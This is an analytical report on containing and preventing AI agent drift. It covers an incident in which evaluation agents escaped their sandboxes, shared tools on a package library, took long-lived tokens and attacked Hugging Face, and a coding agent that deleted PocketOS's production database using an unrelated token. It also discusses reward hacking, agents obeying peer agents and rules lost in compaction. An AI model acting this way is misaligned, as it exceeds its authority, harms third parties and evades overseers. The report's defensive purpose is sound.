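In an invented example, pausing a research run wastes $2,000 of computing an hour, and real drift would do $100,000 of harm an hour. Staff should then pause if they think there is at least a 2% chance that the alert is real. If the agent runs a business service where a pause costs $50,000 an hour, with the same harm from drift, the threshold rises to 33%. The rule is therefore easy to defend for a laboratory's own tests but harder to apply in a hospital or a bank, at least without a fallback that makes pausing cheaper.

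OpenAI also claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would mean a page by the afternoon of 10 July, almost nine days before the alert that set off the response, with ample time to pause the runs.

This claim deserves some caution. OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely, so it knew which behaviour its monitors had to catch. It doesn't report how many other pages the same monitors would have sent that week, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards. A page, like the June alert, also only calls for someone's attention. Even on OpenAI's account, the warning might have come too late for a third party, since the agents were already running code in its computing environment on 9 July.

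### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A response within an hour would be a great improvement on what happened at OpenAI, but an hour can be far too long. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The cause was ordinary software with no AI model, but the case is relevant because the software had live access to the market, worked much faster than people, and did something nobody intended while staff watched. The findings come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

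In the last days of July a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders but missed the eighth. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion in unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion in unintended sales. Over the 45 minutes, the eventual loss averaged around $10 million a minute.

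Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC thinks that proper use of the messages could have prevented the episode, so Knight had a detection problem.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as trading began. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when volume was high, so they couldn't quickly tell what was wrong. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technologists looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven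 servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers too.

Disconnecting the router would have been enough to end the fault, and the diagnosis could have waited. By the time senior staff saw the position growing, a better monitor could have given them more detail, but they lacked a rule, set in advance, to disconnect at a position of that size, whatever the cause.

An automatic cut-off would have been quicker still. The account where Knight's unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a connected limit might have blocked further orders almost immediately. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

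Knight had already had a smaller loss in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but did not ask whether others could also send wrong orders. OpenAI's repair of its package library in early July was similarly narrow. When the SEC (2013) announced its $12 million settlement with Knight, it quoted enforcement official Daniel Hawke, who said firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

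Unlike Knight's trading router, an agent may look for another way to continue its activity and may leave behind something that can start it again. Stopping an agent can therefore take longer.

### What a stop has to cover

Ending an agent's process, meaning the running program itself, is the obvious step. Several other things can carry on without it.

| What responders must deal with | What can happen if they miss it | What ends it |
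|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent keeps acting | End it and block automatic restarts |
| Child processes, including sub-agents | Programs that the agent started keep running, perhaps on other machines | Trace and end everything the run started |
| Credentials | A later agent, or a stranger, uses them to get in | Revoke those the agent received, found or created |
| Scheduled jobs | The work resumes at a set time | Delete the jobs and whatever triggers them |
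| Stored files | Other agents read them, or other programs run them | Isolate them, keeping a copy as evidence |
| Copies of the model | A new run repeats the behaviour | Lock every copy and derived version until someone understands the cause |

The July incident included examples of most of these, in addition to the leftover accounts and keys already described. On 9 July the agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, so the tokens would have kept working even if every run had ended that week. Agents also replaced a trusted software package in the library with one of their own. Any later workload that fetched it could have run the agents' code with no agent present, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The agents had also been keeping files, including credentials and tools, in a user's account at another company.

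Responders can't revoke a credential they don't know about, and agents that work this fast leave behind more credentials, accounts and files than anyone can list in the first hour, so a broad measure has to come first. When OpenAI cut outbound network access for every workload in its research environment on 20 July, the cut also covered leftovers that nobody had found yet. Responders had time to look for individual accounts and files only after that. Where OpenAI could not be sure of finding everything, it rebuilt whole systems, including the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. It moved the main model's files to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

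OpenAI is building a tool that will let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or type of test. The tool should deal well with processes and could help with copies of a model that are still in use. Credentials, scheduled jobs and stored files will still need separate work, so full containment can take longer than halting the evaluations.

How much clean-up to expect depends on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that people set up in advance. These act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and the trouble ends once the breaker cuts the connection that sustained it. Adversarial systems adapt, so for them he recommends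 planned escalation, in which people with the proper authority approve each step and keep checking the result. The steps begin with isolating particular systems, then move to shutting down networks and computing facilities and, in the worst case, cutting power.

Knight's router is a clear case for a circuit breaker. The July agents are harder to classify because they showed no sign of wanting to escape control for its own sake, but worked around defenders as an adversary would. For agents like these, it seems best to trip the breaker at once, as for an accident, and then clean up as if an adversary had been there. Waiting to establish their motives would only lengthen the response gap.

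Gruetzemacher also argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with it, so he wants investment in backup supplies of food, medicine and power. On a much smaller scale, a company that can process its orders by hand for a day will hesitate less before switching off the agent that normally processes them. His framework leaves detection and verification aside, though, so it helps with what a breaker should do but gives little guidance on when it should trip.

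### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest providers to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

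The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a company to act. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, with no government-operated switch. It would have to do so "as soon as practicable", keep the model's files and records, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify. An appeal would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

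Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text Lieu published is narrower, because the Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, the pursuit of a goal nobody intended, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

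An order could therefore shorten the delay between recognition and the stop order when a company knows that its system has drifted but keeps it running, perhaps because stopping would cost too much revenue or because its managers can't agree. The threat of an order might have the same effect earlier.

It could not shorten the delays before recognition, because the government cannot see a company's logs and would mostly depend on being told about incidents. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July, so a report under this rule could have arrived as late as 4 August, six days after the company shut down the last version of the model. Hugging Face's disclosure came sooner, but at that point nobody knew which model to shut down.

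An order also wouldn't speed up the final step, from stop order to containment. The standing duty to maintain a shutdown capability might, since it would force companies to prepare the kind of procedure that Knight lacked. But the required capabilities cover running models and user access, with no mention of credentials, scheduled jobs or files that an agent has left elsewhere, so a company could comply fully and still have most of the clean-up left to do.

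It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the July break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. One could argue that the bill would still apply, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and because some of them ran on a model OpenAI does sell. Congress would do better to settle this in the bill's text.

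WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a Frontier Act that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other House members announced in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and monitoring agents. This is a slower and less dramatic measure than a shutdown power, but it aims to reduce early delays that a shutdown order can't shorten.

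In the Senate, John Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track a separate bill that would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul blocked the bill and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His worry about breadth is reasonable, since switching off a system that people depend on can do harm. The House bill partly addresses this worry by applying only to very large providers and requiring the Secretary to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

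Neither kill switch bill had become law by early December 2026. In late November the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the session ended. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats would have a new chance to regulate AI when they took control of Congress in January, but that President Trump resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

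## The case for limiting in advance what an agent can do

A shutdown order can't help until somebody knows that an agent needs to be shut down, and sometimes nobody finds out until late. An alert may arrive at night, or staff may decide that it needs no action, as OpenAI's staff did in June. People who want to limit agents in advance expect such delays to keep happening, so they would rather make sure that an agent can't do serious harm in the meantime.

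The speed at which agents can fail strengthens the case for limiting their permissions in advance, because a missing permission blocks an action however fast the agent acts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened a workshop on AI incidents that more than 400 people joined. Participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

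A limit also works without anyone having to judge whether the agent has drifted. An agent without access to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, whether it has drifted, misread its instructions or obeyed an attacker. A monitor has to distinguish drift from unusual but legitimate steps, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

The Japan AI Safety Institute argues for better detection alongside prevention because "incidents are inevitable". Accepting this still leaves open how to divide the effort. The argument for putting limits first is that they also cover the incidents that detection misses.

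### Least privilege

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, a principle they called least privilege. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors. This reason applies well to drift, which has no attacker behind it.

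Some of their other principles matter just as much for agents. They wanted systems to refuse access unless someone had explicitly granted it, and to require two separate keys for sensitive operations where possible. They also wanted users to share as few mechanisms as possible, because anything shared can carry information between users. OpenAI's package library, where agents left notes for each other, was a shared mechanism.

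Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so its author can list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so whoever sets its permissions has to guess what it will need and is tempted to grant extra so that the work doesn't stall.

### Network access, direct and indirect

An agent with no network access can damage only what is in its sandbox, and the operator can usually throw the sandbox away. Blocking network access is therefore a good default. If the task needs an outside service, the operator can add that service to an allowlist, a list of the only destinations the agent may reach.

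Saltzer and Schroeder explained why blocking known dangers and allowing everything else is worse than allowing only listed actions. If someone forgets an entry on an allowlist, a legitimate task fails and a user complains, but a missing entry on a blocklist goes unnoticed until a program uses the opening.

An allowlist can still understate what an agent can reach if it covers only direct connections. The workloads in the July incident had no direct internet access, but OpenAI found this insufficient because the workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that might lead outside. A sandbox that can contact only one internal server may in effect have all of that server's connections. The operator has to list what each permitted service can contact, and then what those systems can contact, to know how far the agent can reach.

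### Separate and short-lived credentials

The agents that used OpenAI's package library shared one credential for it. If each agent has its own, the operator can limit each credential to one task and see from the logs which agent did what. Responders can also revoke one agent's credential without interrupting thousands of other runs, so they have one less reason to hesitate.

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from a leak. A stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. A thief can therefore misuse a one-hour token for at most an hour, and a one-year token for up to 8,760 hours. At ten altered records an hour, the maximum rises from 10 records to 87,600.

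Responders will usually revoke a stolen one-year token long before it expires, but only if they know about the theft. If they take 11 days, the thief has 264 hours of access. With a one-hour token, the thief has at most an hour however long responders take, because the token expires whether or not anyone has noticed the theft.

Organisations can be very slow to revoke credentials. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reported that 64% of the valid ones it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). The company benefits if the problem looks bad, but even if the true share were half that, relying on revocation would be unwise.

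Expiry limits misuse only once renewal stops, because an agent that may renew its token every hour keeps its access for as long as it runs. Expiry also did little against the agents in July that obtained a signing key, since they could issue new credentials themselves. An agent that needs only seconds to misuse its access can also do so well before an hour-long token expires.

### Storage that agents share

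Removing shared writable storage mostly limits how fast harm grows. In July, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others through the package library. If agents can't leave files for each other, each has to find its own way out.

If 1,200 agents work separately and each has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping its sandbox during a run, there is about a 70% chance that at least one escapes. Separation is therefore poor protection against a first escape, but on average only 1.2 agents get out. If the first to escape can leave instructions where the others will read them, hundreds more may escape.

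Operators can also separate agents in time by destroying each sandbox, and everything the agent could write to, after a single run, so that a later agent can't pick up an earlier one's tools. This wouldn't remove habits a model learned in training, as OpenAI discovered after rebuilding its library.

Some agents need to work together. OpenAI trains its models to use a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few sub-agents and exchange information with them. A channel like this is easier to monitor and switch off than a file store that was never meant for messages.

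### Approval gates, caps and backups

Approval gates are most useful for irreversible actions. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and five are irreversible, a person can consider those five carefully. Someone asked to approve all 2,000 would probably click through them quickly. The approval must also come through a channel the agent doesn't control. A prompt to type the name of a database before deleting it may slow a careless person, but an agent can type the name itself.

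Caps on time and actions limit how long an agent can continue after its task has stopped making sense. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the message board. Difficulty also mattered, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. A lower cap might have ended many of these runs while the agents were merely stuck. OpenAI had allowed some of the agents far more reasoning than its products do, to measure the most the agents could achieve.

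Even if each agent is limited to 500 actions, 1,200 agents can take 600,000 between them. Operators who run many agents at once therefore also need a limit on the total, and perhaps a much lower one on particular actions such as deletions or payments.

Backups limit what an owner loses when an agent destroys data. With a daily backup, the owner loses at most about a day's changes, plus the time needed to restore the data. This works only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete the backup. Backups can't undo a data leak or recover money already sent.

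### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live copy those businesses depended on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, reported the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

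The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential problem. Without being told to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete data.

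The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with the database, and the most recent one it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

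Railway did recover the data. It keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the restoration itself took about an hour.

Several limits could have changed the outcome.

| Limit | Situation on 24 April | Likely effect |
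|---|---|---|
| Credential that covers only its purpose | A token for managing domains could delete stored data | Railway would have refused the deletion |
| Short credential lifetime | The token was long-lived and saved on the user's machine | It might have expired before the agent found it |
| Approval gate | Railway's programming interface carried out valid requests at once | A person could have refused |
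| Delay before deletion | 48 hours through Railway's dashboard, none through the interface the agent used | Crane could have cancelled it |
| Backups out of reach | Only Railway's off-site copies were | They saved the data |
| Cap on time or actions | Crane mentions none | None, since one request was enough |

Crane and Railway disagree about the first limit. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a token to a workspace, project or environment, but that this token had access to the whole account because the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's explanation is more specific, but the narrower tokens might not have been enough. They restrict where a token works, and Crane also needed to restrict what it could do. If he was managing domains for the live service, a token limited to the live environment would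 still have given access to the database.

PocketOS was also partly responsible. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a sceptical commentary, criticises the company for storing such a token in its code. Crane answers that he would never have stored it if he had known what it could do. That is understandable, but it is a reason not to leave credentials where an agent can read them, since their owner may be wrong about what they allow.

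Faster detection would not have saved the database. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for this field, but the deletion had finished long before then. OpenAI's new goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes allows 200 times as long as the deletion took. A reviewer that examined the request before Railway carried it out could have helped, but it would have been an approval gate, which is a limit set in advance.

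Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those that programs request. This may be the most useful change, because when an agent asks to delete a database, the database's owner now has two days to notice and cancel. No one has to approve each request in advance.

According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions to the agent and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited destructive actions. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advisory. SecureWorld goes further and says the instruction "did nothing". That is true of the deletion but too strong as a general rule. In OpenAI's tests after the July incident, the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model far less likely to compromise infrastructure.

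The "confession" in Crane's title deserves little weight. When asked afterwards to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected. This is plausible, but a model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. The token's powers and the missing delay are better established, since Railway confirms both.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's own service, where the user chooses which projects the agent can access and the tokens are short-lived. These are sensible limits. He also claims that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so its safety depends on what those tools can do.

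### OpenAI's changes to its research systems

OpenAI's sandboxes already had limits in July, and some worked. On 9 July, outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the same agent then got out through the package library. In its August report, the company therefore aims to ensure that one failure doesn't give an agent access to everything else.

OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic across its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. Workloads that it considers high-risk or untrusted are not allowed to access the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific purposes. Other research workloads can use that service to fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.

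High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer and gives the code less access to the real one. Two layers of network control surround it, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI has removed the package library from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can reach.

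OpenAI is also trying to stop workloads from altering their own boundaries, because a firewall offers little protection if the agent behind it can change the rules. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created new entry points from the public internet, potentially exposing a small part of OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI wants these controls to be independent, so that an agent has to defeat all of them, because it no longer assumes that any single one will work. Its agents found flaws that nobody knew about, and it expects staff to introduce others by accident, since research systems change often and several harmless-looking changes can combine to leave a gap.

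Layers of containment protect much better when they fail independently. Suppose that each of two layers has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 0.25% of the time. Now add a 2% chance that a shared weakness, such as a common administrator's credential, disables both. The chance of complete failure rises to about 2.2%, roughly nine times higher. A third layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2%, so removing the shared credential would reduce the risk far more than adding a layer.

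This is hard to achieve because one team often configures all the layers, and one account can often change them. OpenAI plans to test the boundaries regularly with its own models, which should find some shared weaknesses. Its report describes several of the changes as still in progress in August and gives no results showing how well the new arrangement resists agents like those in July.

### The practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA

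The US government published its own advice on 16 October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

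The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

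The new definition fills a gap, because a conventional cybersecurity incident involves somebody acting without authority against a system. Anthropic and Microsoft had both argued that existing federal definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The PocketOS deletion is an example, since Railway's system treated it as a valid request from a customer. It would probably count as a control incident under the new definition, because the agent significantly broke its operator's rules. The agencies also include incidents that involve no hacking, such as unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders or movements of physical equipment.

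Most of their advice on containment matches the limits already described. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators:

- give agents only the access their tasks need;
- use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible;
- confine communication between agents to intended channels;
- restrict network access, with a strict allowlist where possible, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway;
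- find and restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running, copy a model's files or use a model unmonitored;
- prepare ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly.

They also tell operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. This is the most important point in the list, because it changes how much protection operators should expect from the other measures. The technical controls come without numbers, so operators have to decide for themselves how long a credential should last or how many actions an agent may take.

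After an incident, the agencies want affected runs to shut down automatically and similar agents to pause, according to National Law Review. Operators should then revoke the credentials that agents accessed, rebuild compromised systems and check that permissions, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. They should also confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

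That last check is useful, but a system can easily pass it just because the flaw used in the original attack has been fixed. A replay of the June attack might well have failed against OpenAI's repaired library and reassured everyone, although the agents soon found other flaws. A better test would give new agents the same impossible task, in an environment where they can't hurt anyone even if they succeed, and see what else they try.

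The practices are voluntary, though National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. Those companies can't impose every limit themselves. For example, PocketOS could have kept its token away from the agent, but only Railway could have delayed the deletion.

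## The case for preventing drift at its source

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* that if a machine will finish before we have the information to interfere, we need to be certain beforehand that the purpose we gave it is the one we want. PocketOS's founder was in this position in April. He reached his hosting company within ten minutes, but the agent had finished in nine seconds.

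When prevention works, there is no drift to detect or contain, so nobody has to read an alert at night, decide whether to stop a business process or search for leftover credentials. Prevention also helps where limits can't, because an agent needs some access to do its job. An agent that pays invoices must be able to send money, and no permission setting fully separates the payments it should make from those it shouldn't. Caps and approvals reduce the risk, but the remaining risk depends on how the agent behaves.

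Wiener worried mostly about people who state their purpose badly. Clear instructions aren't enough for today's agents, since the agents in July joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they knew it was outside their task. To be sure of an agent's purpose, a developer also has to know what training has taught it to pursue.

### Rewards for shortcuts

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, taking an unintended shortcut scores as high as doing the task as intended. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking.

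OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its investigation, gives an example from training. An agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, after briefly questioning in its chain of thought whether this was allowed. The agent that took administrator rights to change the time on a mock social media post also earned a reward.

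OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main July model. It says that rewarding the behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July, and that caution is appropriate. One would expect the rate to rise if the rewards were responsible, but the model was probably also getting better at finding shortcuts, and OpenAI had tuned its search for such behaviour with hindsight. The general mechanism is much better established than its contribution in this case.

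This is hard to train out by punishing every shortcut, because users often want shortcuts. For example, a coding agent that finds an existing function instead of writing a new one has done well. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the boundary hard to draw. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that doesn't cover any it hasn't observed.

### Impossible tasks and no acceptable way to stop

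Broken tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model attempts a solvable task 1,000 times, succeeding honestly 400 times and by cheating 10 times. Only about 2% of the rewarded attempts involve cheating, so training mostly reinforces honest work. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, the 10 cheats are the only attempts that earn a reward, so training reinforces only cheating.

OpenAI didn't intend to train on impossible tasks, such as the spreadsheet task in May that needed files the agent could not open. The company tries to repair such tasks but says that unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations across very large training runs make it difficult to catch them all.

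Impossible tasks also give an agent a reason to drift during a test. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents with unsolved tasks run longer, but Wijk and colleagues also conclude that having an impossible task drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat.

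The number of impossible tasks may be higher still. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. This seems inconsistent with a test in which models solved 78% of the tasks. One possible explanation is that models cheated on some of the tasks counted as solved, since OpenAI's grader checked the answer and not the method.

The agents didn't know that OpenAI wasn't checking whether their method was legitimate. Most of them already had the correct answer, but they had read the published description of the test and concluded that they would also have to show a legitimate method. They kept attacking Hugging Face for clues about this imagined check, which did nothing to improve their scores. A better grader would not necessarily have helped, because the agents drifted in response to the stricter grader they imagined.

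They also rarely gave up. A model that scores 1 for a solution and 0 for failing or stopping gains nothing by stopping. If the grader gives 0.2 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, stopping scores better once the chance of success falls below 20%. But that chance includes success by cheating, so an agent with a 50% chance of cheating successfully still does better by continuing. The grader must therefore also catch and penalise cheating. If the reward for stopping is too high, the model will abandon tasks that are merely hard.

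OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed its task. These graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the incentive directly, but in August OpenAI described the work as ongoing and reported no measured effect on drift.

### Goals taken over from other agents

Reward for an agent's own task can't explain everything that happened in July. Some agents ran experiments to get results that might help others cheat, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. One agent had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. In its reasoning, it was reluctant to give up its remaining computing budget. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and Wijk and colleagues think it eventually ran the experiment.

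OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, although neither agent had authority over the other.

OpenAI believes this willingness to cooperate came from training in which agents work together through an official tool. Cooperation earned rewards there, and some agents began to cooperate through other channels when they didn't have the tool. In one of the training runs behind the main July model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and one researcher suggested something similar to the outside investigators,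 but they could not check it because training was beyond the scope of their investigation.

Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and did not join in. Others objected to particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a dataset under false pretences. These agents were a minority, but they are some evidence that training can produce agents that refuse in this situation. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials or encounter persuasive peers.

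### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also drift because it no longer has its instructions. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long run fills the context, the agent's software often replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that this is riskier for rules than for goals, because an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user gave in conversation may exist nowhere else.

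*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an everyday example. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it to wait for approval before acting. The agent complied at first. After compaction, the user asked it to continue, and it deleted ten emails without approval. The paper then tests how well different compaction methods preserve similar constraints in chats, tool-use tasks and long research tasks, and whether agents still obey them. It also uses 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects.

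*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises results in which compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of user constraints. These methods usually did worse than leaving the history uncompacted. Extracting the constraints and storing them separately from the summary preserved most of them.

*Governance Decay* (2026) attributes such failures to compaction, which deletes the rule. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this against a rival explanation, that agents follow rules less well as their history grows because the model attends less to each part of it. It gave agents the full history, a summary that kept the limits or a summary that left them out. Agents exceeded their limits in 87% of cases when the summary left them out, and never in the other two conditions. The tests used four domains chosen because they produced many failures, so 87% isn't an estimate for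 ordinary use. The comparison is still convincing, because shortening the history did no harm as long as the limits stayed in it.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Losses can also add up over a long run. A rule with an 80% chance of surviving each summary would have only about a 33% chance of surviving five. Lost instructions can explain why agents forget a limit, though not why they cross one they still know. Storing limits separately, so that they aren't summarized, should prevent much of this forgetting.

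### Drift when a permitted route exists

Agents can drift even when their task is possible, so repairing impossible tasks will not prevent all drift. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that had both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside their authority. In one task, the agent had to draft a follow-up email and already had the contact details it needed. Some agents also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. No attacker was involved, and nothing in the task told them to do this.

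The benchmark contains 648 tasks in seven fields. The researchers ran 13 models on it and collected 25,207 runs, including some that used different agent software. They detected drift with fixed rules that matched each action against a list of violations, and used another model to judge whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
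|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

More capable models generally drifted more. Ministral, a fairly small model, completed fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but completed many more of them within its limits. Llama-4-Maverick's low drift rate is unimpressive because the model did little and so had few chances to drift. Software that separates planning from execution also reduced drift, but it made agents much worse at finishing tasks within their limits.

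This drift was mostly avoidable. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without drifting. The two Qwen models in the table were about equally good at the tasks, but their drift rates differed by 17 percentage points, so a model can drift less without being less capable.

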